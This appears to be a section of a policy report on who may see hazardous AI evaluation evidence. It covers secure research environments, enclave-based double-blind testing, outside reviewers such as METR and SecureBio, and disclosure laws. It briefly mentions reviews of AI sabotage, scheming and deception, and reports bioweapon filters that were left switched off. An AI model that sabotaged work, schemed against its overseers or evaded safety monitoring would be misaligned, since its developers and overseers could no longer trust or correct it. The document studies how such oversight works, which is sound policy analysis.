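An agreement is easier to enforce if users never receive a copy of the data. In a trusted research environment, approved people analyse the data by running their code on a secure system. They cannot remove the data, and somebody checks their results before release.

Health researchers have used such systems for years. Judd describes NIH's All of Us programme, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people. Anyone who accepts the terms online can see its aggregate data. To use individual records, researchers need a verified affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement, and must work on a system that does not allow downloads.

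Operators often organise their rules under five headings known as the Five Safes. The table applies each one to AI evaluation data.

| Heading | What the operator asks | Example for evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | Verify identity, give training and sign an agreement |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approve a check of one claim in a safety case |
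| Safe data | Does the project need all of this detail? | Give a statistician the scores without the questions |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent copying? | Use an isolated computer and record all activity |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something harmful? | Look for quoted questions and answers before release |

These environments protect large sets of model responses much better than individual hazardous test questions. Nobody could memorise thousands of responses or photograph them all unnoticed, but a reader can remember a question that is only two sentences long.

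A custodian can reduce this risk by showing each reviewer only a random sample. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 questions are badly flawed. A reviewer who reads 50 questions chosen at random has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of them. The sample would reveal a widespread problem while keeping nine-tenths of the questions from that reviewer. If only one or two questions were bad, the sample could easily miss them.

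### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, work out in more detail how to match controls to risk. Their proposal covers data for training AI models, not evaluation data. They note that two biological models did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain virus data out of training. Restricting a small amount of new data might therefore keep some dangerous abilities out of future models.

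Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data that could teach an AI model about | Access | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything else in biology, which is the vast majority | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Activity logs, limits on downloads |
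| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment, decoy records that reveal intruders |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural forms, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The same, with facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

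Bloomfield and colleagues call the taxonomy preliminary. It assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability, and they say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from more limited data.

The levels would need changes to suit evaluation data, because they measure what an AI model could learn from a large dataset. An answer key is hazardous mainly because of what a person could learn from it, and it may be short. The idea of adding controls as the risk rises still applies, as does most of the governance advice.

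Some of that advice responds to problems at NIH. Its access committees can take months to review a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board that would write clear rules for everyone, including privately funded researchers. Scientists would be guaranteed a deadline for decisions on their requests and a right of appeal. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

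Trusted research environments are expensive, particularly if people have to train AI models inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared one that small laboratories could use. An environment for reading test questions and analysing scores would need far less computing power, so a custodian of evaluation data could probably run one for much less.

### Hardware that hides the data and the model

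Evaluators also need protection from developers, because developers normally see the private questions evaluators ask their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements did particularly little to protect evaluators' material. Since then, Google DeepMind has tried a technical solution with two sets of outside evaluators.

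The solution relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test runs in four steps:

1. One party starts the enclave with software that both parties have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software, which each party checks against the one it expects.
3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
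4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small pilot that the nonprofit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of secret material, the participants used GPT-2 (an old language model) and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, and all but 71 seconds of that was spent waiting for people.

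The later trial, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), used real secrets. One group of evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither set of prompts was a biological weapons test. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

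According to the technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the parties must still trust the chipmaker to keep its keys secret and not to collude with the cloud company. They must also trust some of the chip's built-in software, which outsiders cannot inspect. In the report's trial, Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators depended on the hardware to keep Google from seeing their prompts.

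This method would suit an evaluator that holds dangerous prompts, such as SecureBio. It would be less useful to a company trying to fix its safeguards, because the company would not see which prompts got past them. It also does not help a reviewer who needs to read a developer's own questions to judge their quality. That reviewer still needs vetting, and so does an evaluator who receives the model's answers.

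Researchers can hide other material in a similar way. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders run tests on a private training dataset without seeing it. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Comparison with a security clearance

A clearance would not by itself entitle anyone to see a company's unclassified data, but it is the obvious standard for judging private vetting.

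| | US security clearance | Private vetting and an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Government investigators examine matters such as criminal record, finances and foreign contacts | The host checks identity, employer, purpose and public records |
| Penalty for a leak | Loss of the clearance, often the job, and possibly prison | Loss of access, a lawsuit and damage to the institution's reputation |
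| Speed | Often months | Potentially days, but sometimes months |
| Foreign reviewers | Rarely eligible | Eligible if the host, export rules and sanctions allow it |

The clearance system has much stronger background checks and penalties than a private host, which cannot search intelligence files and can usually treat a violation only as a breach of contract, not normally a crime. But clearance investigations take months, which is too long for a developer that wants outside comments before releasing a model in three weeks.

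Private vetting does not automatically admit foreign reviewers. NIH requires its repositories to block specified users. OpenAI has a separate GPT-Rosalind plan for academic laboratories, but limits it to American universities, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Foreign scientists may also have doubts. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello thought some would find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government.

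The select agent rules for dangerous pathogens offer a compromise. The Department of Justice carries out a security risk assessment of each person who would handle a listed agent, and the laboratory then decides who gets access. Feldman and colleagues suggest the government could similarly vet people who want to use the riskiest biological AI models, although they consider this their hardest proposal to carry out.

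A check of this kind would also suit people who read the most hazardous evaluation data. It would give a private custodian some of the information that only a government has, and reviewers could still discuss their conclusions in public. Congress would probably have to authorise it.

### Where vetting and agreements fail

The simplest way for vetting to fail is for an approved user to share a password. A professor may lend a login to a student, especially when students cannot apply for themselves. NIH will eventually require verified identities and stronger logins, but for now repositories may use weaker checks, such as confirming that an email address belongs to the right institution. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest physical security keys and software that recognises people by how they type. The typing software must be trained on each user for months, so it would not help with a reviewer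 who logs in for a week.

No check can establish what someone intends to do. Feldman and colleagues admit that a government could set up a fake research institution, and that a real scientist could misuse access slowly and carefully. Screening for intent also flags many honest people. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and a screening method flags 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag about 500 honest people and still have a 10% chance of missing the malicious one. Hosts are better off checking facts, such as whether a project exists, and limiting what any one person can take away.

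Agreements are also hard to enforce abroad. A US court can order a foreign researcher to stop sharing a file, but the researcher may ignore the order, and by then other people may have copies. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share a list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that offenders could not move to another provider. Such a list would need a good appeals process, because one mistaken entry could shut a scientist out everywhere, but Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

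Finally, checks based on institutional affiliation exclude people outside well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello found that common measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated system. NIH's rule that applicants must be senior, permanent employees excludes independent experts, however good. Even scientists who would qualify may be reluctant to apply. Another interviewee said that some might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they revealed their work.

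Requiring an employer's endorsement also weakens the review of AI evaluations, because it excludes some of the most useful critics, who work alone or for very small organisations. A custodian could instead accept references from two recognised specialists and have the critic read the material under supervision on the custodian's computer. This would take a day of somebody's time, but the critic would leave without a copy.

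## How outside reviewers of AI developers get the restricted evidence

Developers show most of their restricted evidence to a few organisations they choose, under individually negotiated contracts, and to government testing institutes. The fullest public records of these reviews cover non-biological dangers, mainly deception by AI systems and the use of AI to speed up AI research. They describe in some detail who removes what from a reviewer's report. Biological evidence seems to go to fewer people, on terms that are less well known.

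### METR's work at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and they have company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

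Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow. It gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Some of the evidence could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training, so Anthropic does not simply publish it.

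Three weeks later, METR published a long assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it, from August 12 to October 29. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

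METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, so the assessment may not be a fair test of the new terms.

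METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

A reviewer who reads both the public and private versions of a document can also tell the public when they differ in tone. According to Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was worded more hesitantly. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible.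 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had less access in its earlier reviews. In March 2026, it reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. For that review, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise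 the public report to match.

In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence informed their conclusions, but they did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out of its report. A reviewer can therefore confirm that an omitted passage would not change the conclusion without checking whether the omission was necessary.

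Giving outsiders this much evidence also creates more places it can leak from. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A biological answer key would be a more attractive target than most of what METR holds.

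### Who reviews the biological evidence

METR does not seem to be the main reviewer for biology. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts up to November 5, 2026, includes reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research, sabotage and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), but no review of a biology section. The closest item is a 2025 summary of METR's advice to OpenAI on experiments with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Those experiments dealt partly with biology.

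Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which has the relevant expertise and made the BioTIER benchmark. SecureBio's published terms largely reverse the usual arrangement, with the evaluator withholding information from the developer. When it runs private tests for a company, SecureBio does not share the solutions or other scoring information for most tasks. It reports only overall statistics so that the company cannot work out which tasks its model failed and train for them. It also plants canary strings, unusual pieces of text that can reveal whether the tests have leaked. SecureBio can refuse to run the tests if a company's protections against their harmful use are inadequate.

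These terms protect SecureBio's questions well, but it is harder to establish how much SecureBio sees of a company's own records, such as its threat models, its uplift studies and the known weaknesses of its safeguards.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that the classifiers meant to block bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. An outsider who checked every benchmark score in the February report could not have found this fault, because it lay in how the company ran its operations. A reviewer with access like METR's and a mandate to examine biology might have found it.

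### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, outsiders assessed whether GPT-5 could plan laboratory work, and also tested it for deception, autonomy and hacking. The assessors used their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and may ask an assessor to delay publication.

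None of the four is mainly a biosecurity organisation. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in examining how models behave and what happens inside them. Apollo looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Biological evidence could still fall within one of the agreed scopes, but the assessors' specialisms make it more likely that OpenAI will keep using other testers for it.

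Delaying publication gives OpenAI time to fix a weakness in its safeguards, but it could also keep a critical report from the public until a model had been on sale for months. An agreement could prevent this by limiting the delay and letting the assessor announce that a report exists and that OpenAI has asked for more time.

METR's earlier work for OpenAI shows that telling readers what is missing can take little effort. After METR evaluated GPT-5, one of its staff, Sato, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. METR has since made such statements routine. In early 2026, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint study of misalignment. METR's *Frontier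 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, have both tested models for biological abilities. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their published biological results came largely from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research, so they mostly published the evidence that least needed protection.

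The British institute has also tested safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, models with fewer restrictions, and access to the reasoning of the software that monitors users. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A government body has the secure systems to handle such reports, and its staff can hold security clearances. Cleared staff can compare a model's abilities with classified information about who might misuse it, which private reviewers normally cannot do.

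Testing is voluntary in both countries. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute (AISI). On December 3, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that AISI was still testing the most capable models before release and had good relations with developers such as Anthropic (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). In that answer, the minister did not mention the reported refusal or biology, or identify which models AISI had tested. Neither country's institute has a general legal duty to publish its findings or to list what it has left out.

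| Reviewer | Is biology in scope? | Who sees the full evidence? | Who decides on redactions? | What does the public learn about them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No published review of a biology section | The METR team, as far as its access goes | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the conclusions depend on it |
| SecureBio | Yes | SecureBio, for its own questions and answers | SecureBio, after the company has identified business secrets | Whether the missing material affects the conclusions |
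| OpenAI's four assessors | Not the main specialism of any | Each assessor, within its agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | No common rule; METR has listed its redactions |
| AISI and CAISI | Yes | Institute staff, as far as the developer agrees | Depends on agreements with developers | No general duty to explain |

### What a reader can check in a system card

A system card is where most readers meet this evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, is a useful example because it credits several outside organisations. An unofficial summary, *SecureBio*, lists the automated biology tests that SecureBio helped to develop:

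- long tasks in virology, which the model carries out in many steps, developed with the consultancy Deloitte and the research contractor Signature Science
- a multiple-choice virology test that uses images as well as text
- a test of whether the model could get around the screening that DNA companies apply to orders
- a set of "creative biology" questions

The second of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, is the easiest to check because SecureBio has described it publicly and outsiders can examine example questions. The questions concern practical laboratory problems whose answers should not be on the internet. Epoch AI, quoting the test's makers, reports that expert virologists who could search online scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A reader who knows a model's score can therefore compare it with the experts' average.

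The long virology tasks are closer to the real danger, so the developer has more reason to keep them private. Readers learn only the subject, the format and the names of the organisations involved. Without the tasks and the marking scheme, nobody outside can judge whether a high score means the model produced a workable plan or one that only looked good to the grader.

Credit to outside parties can also be ambiguous. If SecureBio helped write a test and Anthropic ran it, Anthropic still produced the score and judged how hard its staff tried to get the model's best performance. A card could remove the ambiguity by naming who wrote each test, who ran it and who interpreted the result.

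Readers have the most difficulty with the final step, from scores to a verdict about risk. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A mistake in the second verdict would be dangerous because it would give false reassurance, whereas a mistake in the first, which led to more caution, would mostly cost Anthropic money and frustrate biologists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Readers can debate this in general terms, but they cannot settle it for a particular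 model without seeing the private results.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The laws differ mainly in how much unpublished information a public authority sees.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how it manages risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report covers the results of the risk assessment and includes any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Help with chemical,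 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

Under the Code, the public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to tell readers what they removed, but the AI Office has the fuller version and can compare the two.

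California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers send summaries of risks from internal use of their own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

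SB 53 also has the most specific rule on redaction. A developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published document, it must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A biological hazard would normally count as a public safety matter, so a company that removed its uplift results would have to state that it had done so and why. The law does not automatically require the company to give any official the full version.

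New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, and the amendments brought it close to California's law, with similar publication duties and grounds for redaction. Its main additions are an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents.

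How much biological evidence these duties produce depends on what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

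### Whether a claim of hazard can hide weak evidence

As Epoch AI's criticism implies, a developer that decides which of its own evidence is too hazardous to share can use that claim to hide weak or embarrassing evidence. Outsiders can't easily contest the claim, because they would need the evidence to show that it was harmless, and a critic who presses for details about weapons can look irresponsible. The lack of public proof that any developer has done this deliberately is not very reassuring, because the existing arrangements would seldom reveal it.

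Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse. In its assessment, METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason alone was enough to remove most of the key evidence from a report that contained no dangerous biology. A biological report could lose material for both safety and commercial reasons, and a reader could not tell which reason explained a given gap. The difference matters because an independent virologist can judge whether a passage would help an attacker, but only the company can say how valuable its secrets are.

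One response is attestation, which McCaslin and colleagues included in the STREAM standard. METR's statements about redactions put this into practice, though its published reviews of Anthropic do not include one for biology. The value of attestation depends on the reviewer's competence and willingness to criticise. METR's reviews show some willingness, and its funding makes criticism easier. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can withstand losing a developer's goodwill. A small biosecurity group whose income came from the companies it assessed would be in a weaker position. Anthropic accepts that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

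In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that attestation requires too much trust. Cotra thinks reviewers should publish as much of their empirical evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and need to trust the reviewer only not to lie. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, nobody else can tell whether it investigated well, and companies could choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Published evidence would also let developers learn from one another's safety work and bring in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development.

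Cotra was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where most obstacles to openness are commercial. In biology, some of the evidence is dangerous in itself, so Cotra's standard can apply only in part. A reviewer could publish the details that STREAM calls for, such as how the graders worked, while keeping the tasks and answers private. Readers could then spot a careless evaluation, but they would still have to trust the reviewer on whether the tasks resembled real weapons work.

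A second reply is for the developer to give a reason for each redaction. American courts already require something similar in public records disputes, where an agency that withholds documents usually has to give the court an itemised list, known as a Vaughn index, of each withheld part and the exemption that covers it. If the list is not convincing, the judge can read the documents privately. An entry in a developer's list might read, "Reference answers to 50 questions; withheld as hazardous; the conclusion depends on them; an outside virologist has read them." Such an entry would show readers where the argument rests on unseen evidence while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

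SB 53 requires part of this in California. METR voluntarily did some of it in a table, but the company did not have to defend each cut. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR report. According to Faisal, Byrne wanted the company to explain each redaction if it refused. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave a single reason for all the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

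The third reply is an appeal to a public body, and no regular procedure for one exists. Byrne's committee nearly improvised one. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, an answer sent the same day, Byrne (2026) conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that they could still be shown to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This distinction is sound and also applies to hazardous biology, where a reason not to publish something seldom rules out showing it to anyone.

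A committee of politicians, however, is poorly qualified to judge a virology answer key, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. AISI would be better qualified to read the withheld material and announce whether the claim of hazard was justified. But it tests models by agreement, and a company that disliked one of its rulings could decline to submit the next model. Anthropic declined to submit a model in September, though its reasons may have been quite different. The EU's AI Office has more power, because the AI Act lets it demand information from providers and fine those that refuse. It could check a published summary against the full report and tell the public whether the omissions were justified. The Code does not require the Office to do this, nor does it give outside scientists the right to ask for a ruling if they suspect that a company is hiding weak evidence.
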